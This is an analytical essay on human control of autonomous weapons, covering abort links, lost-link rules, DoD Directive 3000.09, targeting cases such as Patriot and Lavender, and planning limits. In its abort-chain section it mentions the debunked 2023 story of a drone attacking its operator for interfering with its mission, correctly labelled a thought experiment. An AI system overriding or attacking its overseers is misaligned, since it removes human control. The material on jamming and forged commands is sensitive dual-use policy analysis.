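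The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that training had been too short and had relied on rote drills, which got crews certified but did not teach them to question the system. The Army had also cut training and crew experience after the 1991 war. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

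The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley doubts this can be enough, because reliable supervision may be too much to expect of anyone. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information, and puts more weight on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software.

The Tornado case gives some support to both sides. A crew practiced at spotting false alarms might have waited, but a narrower missile profile or having the missing IFF codes could have prevented the alarm without relying on the crew's judgment.

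After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval. The batteries launched no more missiles during the war. Hawley points out that this was partly luck, because no more ballistic missiles came and crews would often have had too little time to ask for approval. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

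### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender is an Israeli system that recommends people as targets. It is not a weapon, and officers decide whether to attack the people it recommends. In an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to report how the army had used Lavender in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the main check was that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

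The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and neither side published logs, so outsiders cannot check the accounts against recorded data as Fogarty's team did.

If the reported figures are right, a reviewer would need about five and a half hours to check 1,000 recommendations, of which about 100 would be wrong. Checking that the target was a man would catch very few of those errors. If the software had confused a militant with another man who had a similar name or had taken over his phone, even an attentive reviewer would have approved the wrong person. To catch that mistake, the reviewer would have had to examine the evidence linking the man to an armed group.

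An attack on a correctly identified target could also cause great civilian harm. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats reports that the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking target, often at the family home. The 10% figure measures how often targets were misidentified, not how many bystanders an attack killed.

The Patriot crews had little time because they believed a missile was coming. Nothing comparable forced reviewers to decide about a name on a list in 20 seconds. Commanders could have allowed five minutes for each name, but 1,000 recommendations would then have taken about 83 hours, so they would have needed more reviewers or fewer attacks. The Lieber Institute piece argues that such volumes can make oversight nominal even under a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment."

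### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

On many Ukrainian attack drones, the pilot chooses a target and marks it in the video before terminal guidance software flies the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Much of the benefit comes from the drone no longer needing a steady radio link, which jamming often breaks near the target.

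These drones are semi-autonomous, and the pilot has already studied the target to mark it. But the guidance is most useful when the pilot has lost the link and so cannot see a civilian approach the vehicle or call off the drone. Bondar's figures also measure only whether drones hit the targets their pilots chose, and not whether those targets were correct.

### Attacks that people stopped

Rogers refused a request from his adviser to engage Flight 655 at 20 miles, less than two minutes before he fired on it, because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. The veto was correct and gave the crew more time to discover their mistake, but during that time they wrongly reported to him that the aircraft was descending.

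Other decisions not to fire are recorded mainly as statistics or anecdotes. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The U.S. Department of Defense report mentions no shootdown resulting from these challenges. The count doesn't show how often a crew came close to firing, or who talked them out of it.

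A news report in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot operators in 2003 who saw spurious missile tracks and wondered whether they were real. Any false track they correctly ignored was a success for human supervision, but no inquiry examined such cases. Hawley knows of close calls in 1991 only from anecdotes.

Failures of human supervision leave more public evidence than successes. A wrong attack leaves wreckage and grieving families, and often leads to an inquiry. After a correct veto, the aircraft lands, its passengers never know that anyone considered shooting it down, and the operator may never learn what it was. Even if crews stopped eight of every ten wrong attacks, most of the public evidence would come from the other two. An army could correct for this by recording every attack that an operator stopped and later identifying the target.

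Even when an inquiry takes place, it may focus on the people at the consoles. *Machine Failing* counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page report on the Vincennes, and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

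## Sending an abort command and what the weapon does if the link fails

An operator who recognizes the drilling rig in time and presses the abort button still depends on the equipment that carries the command to the munition. The time budget allowed half a second to send the command and half a second for the munition to respond, assuming everything worked.

### From the button to the weapon

An abort command has to pass through authentication, transmission, receipt and execution, and a confirmation should then come back.

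To prevent anyone with a suitable transmitter from calling off the attack, the ground station typically adds an authentication code to the abort command, calculated from the message and a secret key. The munition repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. The calculation should also include the time or a running number. Otherwise, an enemy could record a genuine abort and replay it later.

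Authentication can also make a munition reject its own operator's abort command if the munition's key is out of date. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado similarly lacked one set of identification codes because nobody had loaded them.

The station then transmits the command, directly or through a relay aircraft or satellite. It can repeat the message in case the munition receives a damaged copy. If each attempt has a 50% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 87.5%. This assumes that the attempts fail independently, but a hill or a jammer may block all three.

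After receiving the command, the munition has to break off. The stop function is safer on separate hardware, because a fault in the targeting software may be the reason for the abort. A hypothetical scenario illustrates why the software that pursues the target should not also control the abort. In it, a US Air Force drone attacks its operator because the operator is interfering with its mission. The story spread in 2023 as an account of a real simulation, but no such simulation took place, and the Air Force source later called it a "thought experiment" (Bode and Watts, 2023, on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross).

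If no confirmation arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the command or the reply failed to get through. It is sensible to press the button again, so a second press must not undo the first, as it would on an on–off switch. The display should also distinguish "command sent" from "attack broken off", or the operator may turn to another munition too early.

The first four steps determine whether the attack stops. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, about 4 aborts in 100 will fail.

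Even a successful abort may not protect the drilling rig for long. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande expect that software coordinating whole fleets of drones will soon select and engage targets without an operator in the loop. They want Directive 3000.09 to treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. If the rig stays on the target list after an operator aborts one munition, the software could send another. The operator therefore needs a way to cancel the target as well as the munition.

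### What stopping means for different weapons

| Weapon | What the operator can do after firing | What may still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gun | Cease fire | Shells already in the air fly on |
| Interceptor with a radio link | Destroy it or steer it away | Debris falls |
| Fire-and-forget missile without a link | Nothing | The attack goes ahead |
| Missile that follows the operator's laser or wire | Steer it towards empty ground | It explodes there |
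| Missile with a two-way link | Divert it or, on some designs, destroy it | It needs somewhere safe to go |
| Loitering munition with a wave-off | Break off the dive, climb and circle | It still carries a warhead and must come down |

A gun stops firing quickly, but shells already in the air keep going. If it fires 50 rounds a second and the shells take two seconds to reach the target, 100 shells are in the air when the gun stops. A half-second delay in the command lets the gun fire another 25.

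Cancelling an interceptor's original target may not stop it from hitting something else. In the second Patriot shootdown, there was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy jet instead. A safe abort has to destroy the interceptor or keep it from finding a new target.

Missiles that a person steers all the way to the target are among the easiest to divert. The 2023 directive does not apply to them because it excludes manually guided munitions, such as laser- or wire-guided ones.

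For loitering munitions, the main public evidence is how companies describe their products. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) found that most existing models are advertised as having human approval of strikes, a two-way datalink and an "abort/wave-off" capability. Its companion, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), covers the technical details of 24 models. An advertised wave-off is evidence that the designers included one, but not that it works near a jammer or late in a dive.

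The warhead may still be armed after a wave-off. Some fuzes can return to a safe state after arming. Once armed, a munition without such a fuze may be able to circle again but not land safely.

### Delay, distance and jamming

On a direct link, a radio signal travels 200 km in less than a thousandth of a second, so distance alone adds almost no delay. A relay satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, adds roughly a quarter of a second in each direction. Compressing the video and passing it through networks can add more.

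Both the picture the operator sees and the abort command arrive late, and the two delays add up. In the earlier example of an 8-second dive, the abort needed 7 seconds. If the picture is one second old and the command takes one second to arrive instead of half a second, the abort needs 8.5 seconds and fails. *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists 600 km/h as the fastest cruising speed. At that speed, a munition covers 83 metres in half a second.

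INSS puts the operational range of loitering munitions at 5 to 2,500 km, but the limit for communication with the ground at about 200 km. Beyond that distance, the munition needs a relay or has to fly without an operator.

Hills and the curvature of the Earth can break a direct link much sooner. Over flat ground, the limit is roughly:

distance in km = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √munition height), with heights in metres

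An operator with a 9-metre antenna can reach a munition circling at 500 metres from about 104 km away. If the munition is 80 km away and dives straight down, it drops below the horizon at about 270 metres, 4.6 seconds into the dive. The operator then loses the ability to abort 3.4 seconds before the munition reaches the last abort point at 100 metres.

Jamming also tends to get worse near the target. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if the operator is 20 km from the munition and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger. Frequency-hopping radios and directional antennas reduce the problem, but a strong, close jammer may still block the command.

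Jamming may block the abort command without blocking the video. If a jammer beside the target overwhelms the munition's receiver, the operator's receiver, 20 km away, may still get a clear picture. The operator could then see that the munition is heading for a drilling rig, press the abort button repeatedly and watch the munition hit the rig.

### Ukraine and the problem of the link

If a munition aborts its attack whenever it loses its link, an enemy can protect every rocket launcher within range of a jammer. If the munition carries on instead, the enemy can use the same jammer to prevent the operator from calling off the attack.

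Bondar and Mande write that today's uncrewed systems share one critical weakness, their dependence on the link to the operator. Most fall or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. Drones fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so both armies have a strong reason to make them less dependent on radio.

Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones is a compromise in which an operator approves the attack and the drone can finish it after the link fails. The approval may be out of date by the time the drone strikes. A drone that flies the last 900 metres at 30 metres per second takes half a minute, long enough for a person to walk about 45 metres. A target vehicle may also pass behind a barn, and the software may start tracking a similar vehicle on the other side.

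A drone with onboard guidance can steer itself while keeping its receiver on, so the pilot can still abort the attack whenever a command gets through. This is better than either depending on the link for guidance or giving up the abort entirely, because jamming no longer protects the target and the pilot loses the abort only while the link is down. During that time, however, the pilot cannot call off the drone if a civilian walks up to the target vehicle.

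Some weapons do without the operator's approval too. According to INSS, loitering munitions that home in on radar signals can be fully autonomous, whereas camera-guided ones need an operator to select the target and trigger the attack. INSS assumes that better target recognition will remove that difference. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that handles everything from navigation to the choice of target and attack, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U. (Later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, so it is unclear exactly where they draw the line.)

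### Choosing a rule for a lost link

Designers first have to define a lost link. The ground station can send a short signal several times a second, and the munition can treat the link as lost if the silence exceeds a set limit. If the limit is one second, a brief interruption will end some attacks that should have continued. If the limit is ten seconds, a munition that loses its link at the start of the 8-second dive will pass the last abort point before it treats the link as lost.

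The designer can choose among at least five rules for what the weapon does if its link fails. The table applies each rule to a munition that loses its link while tracking a vehicle.

| Rule | If the vehicle is a drilling rig | If it is a real launcher | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return | No attack | No attack | The munition needs navigation, fuel and a safe place to land |
| Hold, by circling | No attack unless the link comes back | No attack unless the link comes back | The fuel runs out, so another rule must follow |
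| Self-deactivate | No attack, but the munition may fall nearby | No attack | The army loses the munition |
| Continue only against an approved target | Attack if the operator approved it by mistake | Attack if the operator approved it | The approval may be out of date |
| Continue freely | Attack | Attack | Nobody can correct the software |

A munition programmed to return when it loses its link may be unable to find its way, because an enemy that jams the radio may also jam satellite navigation. It could also lead the enemy back to the launch crew. A designer can combine rules, for example by having the munition circle for two minutes and then self-destruct over an empty area.

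The fourth rule suits a semi-autonomous weapon because the operator has approved a target. On a supervised autonomous weapon, the designer would have to treat the absence of a veto as approval.

The number of correct attacks lost by stopping depends on how often the software is right. Suppose 80 munitions each lose their link after matching a vehicle, and nine in ten matches are correct. Stopping them all prevents 8 wrong attacks and gives up 72 correct ones, so stopping is worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than nine times as bad as a missed launcher. Heavier jamming increases both numbers but not their ratio. If only one match in four is correct, as in the earlier example with 2 launchers and 500 other trucks, stopping prevents 60 wrong attacks and gives up 20 correct ones.

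Over farmland, this makes a strong case for holding fire and then deactivating if the link fails. A ship under missile attack has more to lose by holding fire, but its crew has a better way to abort than by radio, because a cable or a switch on the weapon works without the radio link.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 edition of the U.S. Department of Defense directive had an explicit rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms (the fourth rule in the table). If communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon was not to select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The rule did not require the weapon to stop engaging targets the operator had already selected.

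The January 2023 edition omits that sentence. It mentions "communications degradation" and jamming only in a list of possible causes of failure.

The omission may matter less than it appears, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of weapons with such a mode unless an exemption applies. But reviewers can approve the weapon, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The old sentence also did not cover supervised autonomous weapons. A supervised weapon that loses its link is unsupervised until the link returns, and the 2023 text has no specific rule for that period.

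US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Scharre points out that the limit on area was new in 2023, and concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

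The directive sets no maximum for the time or the area, so the area could be one farm or a whole province if that is what the commander intends. A munition that reaches either limit without a link cannot get further input, so it has to end the engagement. If it loses the link before then, the directive allows it to continue.

The directive's requirements for a stop function are just as general. Trained operators must have clear procedures to deactivate functions and "transparent feedback on system status", which would cover the confirmation step. The department's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The directive does not specify how quickly an abort must work or how much jamming it must withstand. For supervised weapons, the definition requires only that operators be able to intervene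 before damage becomes unacceptable.

In one respect, the 2023 edition made the radio link more important. The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they defended manned bases or vehicles. Scharre explains that people on the spot could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text extends the exemption to networked weapons located away from the base they defend, and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Scharre's example is an Aegis system on an uncrewed vessel. If the link to that vessel fails, nobody is on board to turn the system off.

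President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which ordered the latest update, also concerns control after deployment. According to CSIS, it requires that people be able to monitor what AI systems do and take corrective action. A weapon that keeps operating freely after losing its link would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, unless the requirement allows corrective action to wait until after the attack.

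### Testing an abort

Engineers can test most of the abort chain on a bench or in simulation, then confirm the results in flights with inert warheads. They need to send abort commands during every stage of an attack, including just before the last point at which the weapon can still abort, and repeat the tests with a weak or jammed link.

A useful tool for this is the directive's "state transition matrix", a table of how a system can move from one operating state to another. For the munition, the states might be searching, tracking, announcing an attack, diving and breaking off. Testers can check that an abort leads safely out of each one. When the software changes, the directive requires new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work, and changes to the matrix may require testing the whole system again.

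Average response times can be misleading. If 95 aborts in 100 take half a second and the other 5 take three seconds, the average is about 0.6 seconds. The operator in the earlier example had one second to spare, so those five aborts would come too late.

High reliability also takes many tests to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that an abort works at least 99% of the time, testers need 299 successes in a row. For 99.9%, they need almost 3,000. The five operating states above and three link conditions (good, intermittent and lost) make 15 combinations, and 299 trials of each would take 4,485 runs. Few armies would fly that many munitions, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation, whose accuracy depends on how well it models the jamming.

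The directive does not set a required success rate for aborts. It tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does not specify them. It also defines minimizing failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether a weapon's abort is reliable enough.

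### False commands and falling munitions

An abort function gives an enemy a way to interfere with the weapon. A forged abort could save a targeted launcher or leave a ship undefended, and a forged approval could send a munition into a crowd. The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm that interference could cause.

US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described a political motive for such interference in a letter to the defense secretary. He warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths so that allies would restrict American access to their bases or airspace. He also asked how the Pentagon would reduce these risks if it shortened testing.

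Swarms make the choice of keys harder. If one key can stop 100 munitions, an operator can halt them all with a single command, but so can an enemy who steals the key. Separate keys limit the damage from a theft, but the ground station then has to authenticate 100 commands, and some of the munitions may be out of contact. Over farmland, where a false abort usually means only a missed target, an army could reasonably accept a higher risk of forged aborts than of forged approvals.

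An aborted munition also has to come down somewhere. INSS lists warheads from 0.5 to 50 kg. A munition that self-destructs scatters fragments below it, while one that crashes without exploding may leave a live warhead in a field. If a jammer cuts the links to dozens of munitions at once, a self-deactivation rule could bring them all down on the same village. Planners can reduce this danger by choosing an empty crash area, but they need to load its coordinates before launch because a munition cannot receive new ones without a link.

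## Limits set before launch

A munition that has lost its link can follow only the instructions it carried at launch. Before launch, people decided where it may search, what it may attack and when it must stop. Several writers conclude that control lies mainly in these earlier decisions, and that too much of the debate is about the operator at the screen.

### Control through planning, design and command

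Merel Ekelhof made this case in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog. Her example is a routine air strike, reconstructed largely from interviews, in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target, and planners have estimated the likely harm to civilians and recommended a satellite-guided bomb. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it. The pilot never sees the compound or assesses whether the attack is lawful.

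Judged alone, this pilot looks much like the person who presses "fire" whenever a computer says to. Ekelhof thinks the better question is whether the military organization as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. On this view, the people who set objectives, approve targets and choose weapons all share control.

The argument works well for the compound because a person chose that compound. Ekelhof extends it to targets that turn up during a mission, while accepting that the pilot's role may then be very different. The extension is harder to defend for an autonomous weapon. When a munition searches farmland, nobody in the chain has considered the particular truck it hits, and adding more people to the chain does not mean that any of them decided to hit that truck.

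In *Magnifying human confusion*, written for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Heather Roff argues that meaningful human control always meant processes and rules, never physical control over a weapon. Roff, who wrote the 2016 briefing with Moyes, says he tied control to individual attacks to limit when and where weapons could operate, for example by geofencing, in which software keeps a weapon inside set coordinates.

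The legal scholar Lena Trabucco looks further back, to the designers' decisions. In a hypothetical case she wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute, a drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle on a remote road, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operators to authorize a strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco asks why everyone would then discuss only the operator, and not the developers or the planner who authorized strikes in remote areas. The case supports her point even more strongly than she notes, because someone must have designed the drone to fire without an answer, so the request for approval gave the operator only a chance to veto the strike.

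Trabucco's later article for Just Security divides the work among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose training data and displays, commanders decide whether and where to use the weapon, and operators guide it, observe it and end its attacks. In some ways, operators have the least control.

"Meaningful human command" belongs to the same school of thought. Devitt (2023) introduced the phrase along with "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record the treatment they want if they can no longer speak. Before deployment, a commander would record what a weapon may do in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for a machine that acts on its own within a commander's intent. The "Yes and No" ratings in their paper come from a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker. Hepworth and colleagues raise shared understanding,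 commander's intent, orders and initiative to a qualified "Yes" and leave mutual trust at "No". They base the higher ratings on a story they wrote about a robot vehicle, which illustrates what they hope machines will do but is not evidence that machines can do it.

### One mission and six limits

Suppose an army sends ten munitions to search 100 square kilometres of farmland for three hours, and jamming cuts every link at launch. Two rocket launchers operate there. Fifty other trucks are in the area at the start and 150 more arrive each hour, so the munitions examine 500 in total. As in the earlier example, the software flags 90% of launchers and 1% of other trucks. If the munitions attack everything they flag, they destroy on average 1.8 launchers and 5 other trucks.

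The table applies six limits to this mission, first one at a time and then together.

| Limit | Other trucks examined | Wrong attacks, on average | Most wrong attacks possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| Target type: only matches beside a fresh rocket launch | 500 | 1 | 10 |
| Area: 20 km² | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Duration: 30 minutes | 125 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Engagements: two munitions | Fewer than 500 | About 1.5 | 2 |
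| Civilians: a curfew keeps four trucks in five away | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Reauthorization: every 10 minutes | 75 | 0.75 | 10 |
| All six | 3 | 0.006 | 2 |

**Target type.** The first limit is based on the assumptions that the munition may attack only after its own heat sensor records a nearby launch, and that this requirement cuts false matches from 1% to 0.2%. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC observes that armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A purpose-built launcher fits that description. A farm truck with rocket tubes bolted to its bed becomes a target only through its use, which its shape may not reveal, so a cautious planner would leave such trucks out of the profile and accept that some will escape.

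A smaller search area contains fewer trucks, and reconnaissance can cover it more thoroughly before launch. However, a munition whose satellite navigation fails may fail to detect that it has crossed the boundary. Planners therefore need a margin around the edge and a rule that ends the search when the munition's position becomes uncertain.

**Duration.** Shortening the search to a sixth of its length reduces the number of trucks by only three-quarters, because 50 were there from the start. A shorter search also keeps the munitions from acting on old information. An area may be free of civilians only at certain hours, for example before the farm workers arrive.

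A cap on the number of engagements is the only limit in the table that lowers the worst case. The averages treat each mistake as independent, but software that mistakes one drilling rig for a launcher will probably make the same mistake with every identical rig. If a drilling company drives eight of them through the area, a weapon with ten munitions could destroy the whole convoy. Limiting it to two munitions would mean it could attack at most two rigs.

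**Presence of civilians.** In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues distinguish control over the environment from limits on the weapon and from live supervision. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons already operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. An army can fence off its own base, but it can rarely enforce a curfew on farmland that the enemy holds. It is often more realistic to use the weapon somewhere without civilians, and Trabucco suggests most of the sea and uninhabited deserts and forests.

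A reauthorization rule requires the munition to get fresh permission every ten minutes or end its search. If the link is cut, the search ends within ten minutes, but while the link works the army can keep renewing permission for the full three hours. The army therefore loses search time only when nobody can supervise. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes Directive 3000.09's similar rule for unfinished engagements as control in the sense of a "finger on the button".

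Limits set before launch protect people only if the weapon stops when it gets no reply from its operator. In a story by Hepworth and colleagues, a robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to surgery must notify the commander of any route change that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards. Continuing is sensible for an ambulance, because stopping could kill the patient, but a munition that treated its limits the same way would keep searching for targets after its permission ran out.

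Together, the six limits reduce the average number of wrong attacks per mission from 5 to 0.006, or about one in every 167 missions. The reduction is this large partly because the example treats the limits as independent, and real limits would not be entirely independent.

The restricted mission also destroys fewer launchers. If each launcher fires once an hour at an unpredictable moment, it has one chance in six of firing during the ten minutes. The munitions then destroy 0.3 launchers on average, if both launchers are inside the smaller area. Six such missions would destroy 1.8 launchers, as many as one unrestricted mission, but 0.036 other trucks instead of 5. The main disadvantages for the army would be the extra flights and the rockets that the enemy fires in the meantime.

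### Kwik's framework

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik puts these decisions in order for the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon. His sequence combines proposals that governments, organizations and scholars made between 2013 and 2021.

The sequence starts with awareness. Before the farmland mission, the deployer needs to know that the software confuses drilling masts with launch rails (technical awareness), that a drilling company is working in the district (contextual awareness), and how the munition will behave there, including when the enemy jams it or sets out decoys (interaction awareness).

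The next step is "weaponeering", the choice of weapon. Because there are rigs on the roads, the deployer may decide that the army should send a remotely piloted drone or nothing. Kwik calls this choice the ultimate form of human control.

If the deployer still wants the munitions, the next step is context control, which has three parts. System control covers the weapon's settings, such as the target profile. Operational control covers the area, time and surroundings. Linked control is the live connection through which an operator supervises and intervenes.

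Awareness and context control together make the outcome predictable. They also make the deployer accountable, because the deployer knew the risks and chose the limits. After the mission, the army examines what the weapon hit and uses the findings to plan the next mission. If the wreckage includes a drilling rig, the deployer should narrow the target profile or move the search.

Tighter limits can therefore make up for gaps in knowledge. A deployer who has no figures for drilling traffic could send one munition for ten minutes instead of ten munitions for three hours. But a deployer who does not know that the software confuses drilling rigs with launchers has no particular reason to avoid the roads that rigs use. A peer reviewer of Kwik's article raised a related concern that the article may underestimate how opaque AI is.

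System control includes a switch that determines whether the weapon can learn during the mission. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that weapons which keep learning after deployment make earlier legal reviews meaningless. Turning learning off answers that objection, but the weapon then cannot adapt.

Kwik found general agreement on every part of the framework except linked control. Some writers consider a live link essential, while others deny that the law always requires one. Kwik includes linked control and leaves the dispute open. The method could not have settled it, because Kwik gave every source equal weight and looked for common ground. That approach can show what people have asked for, but not which measures prevent harm.

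### What planners cannot see

Trabucco, who supports early control, concedes that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings will change, and that no testing regime can predict every outcome. The ICRC concludes that whoever uses an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it could make, over the whole area and period of its use, taking into account reasonably foreseeable changes.

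Suppose reconnaissance shows an empty farmyard when the weapon is launched, and people arrive there at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that someone has arrived is about 8% after ten minutes and 78% after three hours. A shorter time limit therefore reduces the risk, but a planner 50 kilometres away still cannot see a family that has just driven in. The software may correctly identify a launcher parked in the yard and carry out an attack that the commander would have called off.

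In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch government's position that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning. They accept this to some extent for targets that planners already know and have mapped, but not for targets of opportunity. Their example is Israel's Harpy NG, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. During that time the enemy may drive a mobile radar from an empty field to a place beside a school or hospital, where it would still be the type of target the planners allowed.

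Tests also miss errors that no person would make. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite image-recognition systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Testers found those errors by looking for them, but nobody can list in advance everything that software might mistake for a rocket launcher. An operator who sees a school bus can recognize the software's error even if nobody anticipated it.

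### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles that a person must fill for control to be meaningful. As a "fail-safe actor", the person keeps a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person can bear criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a human, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. This last role protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

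Planners can fill part of the first role, as the farmland mission shows, but only for failures they can foresee or contain.

The second role is harder. Criminal responsibility generally requires intent or knowledge, and Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that after a bizarre error a commander could plausibly plead ignorance. Kwik replies that if a deployer understood the weapon and still failed to set the limits a reasonable officer would have set, the deployer caused the violation. This is convincing if tests had shown that the weapon confused drilling rigs with launchers. If nobody could have foreseen the error, the gap in responsibility remains, and a live operator does not necessarily close it. An operator who had eight seconds and a display that labelled the rig a launcher may have no more guilty knowledge than the commander.

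For the third role, the commander's decision matters. A commander who sends a munition against one known launcher has made a decision about the crew inside it, whereas one who sends munitions to look for launchers has decided only about a type of vehicle. A supervisor with a veto makes the missing decision about the crew only by actually considering the attack, which the supervisor may never do. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule that a person must approve attacks even where there are no civilians lets someone check whether the targets are wounded or surrendering.

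### Which failures need a live operator

| Failure in the farmland mission | What early limits can do | What a live operator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software confuses rigs with launchers, as tests had shown | Prevent most cases | Catch some, with time and a clear picture |
| Ten munitions repeat one mistake | Cap the number of attacks | Stop the later attacks |
| The link fails | Stop the search | Nothing |
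| The attack is too fast for human judgment | Restrict where and what it may hit | Nothing |
| The software mistakes an object nobody had thought of | Cap the number of attacks | Recognize it and abort |
| Workers walk up to a real launcher | Make this rarer | See them and abort |
| The launcher's crew surrenders | Almost nothing | Recognize it and abort |
| A ceasefire begins | End the mission soon afterwards | Recall the munitions at once |

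Limits set before launch are the better protection in the first four cases, and the only protection in the third and fourth. They work at any speed and under any jamming, and they do not depend on an operator's attention late in a watch. In the last four cases, the decisive fact appears after launch. Planners can make these situations rarer or limit the damage, but only a person who is watching can respond when one arises, and only if the link works and the last abort point has not passed.

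An army therefore cannot treat the two kinds of control as interchangeable. If it expects people to move around the search area, it needs the limits, a live operator, and a munition that stops searching when the link fails. On the open sea, far from shipping lanes, tight limits could cover nearly everything in the table, although a warship's crew can still surrender.

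## What the law of war requires of someone who can stop an attack

Article 57 of Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. For example, if workers walk up to a targeted launcher after the munition has taken off, only someone who is watching can call off the attack. The article does not mention autonomous weapons, and lawyers disagree about whether it requires anyone to be watching and whether it rules out weapons that nobody can stop.

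### The duties in Article 57

| Provision | What it requires | What that could mean over farmland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | Care during the flight, before any attack |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Find out whether the truck is a launcher |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | All feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics | Pick a weapon, place and hour that endanger fewer people |
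| 57(2)(a)(iii) | No attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Spare a launcher parked among many workers |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if either problem becomes apparent | Break off the dive |
| 57(2)(c) | Effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit | Tell farmers to stay away |
| 57(3) | Between targets of similar military value, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Attack the launcher farther from the farmhouse |

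The three duties in 57(2)(a) apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the text does not specify who must cancel or suspend one. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads the duty to cancel or suspend primarily as a personal duty of every member of the armed forces who, during an operation, learns something the planners did not know. On this reading, a supervisor who recognizes the drilling mast must abort, even if a commander approved the search.

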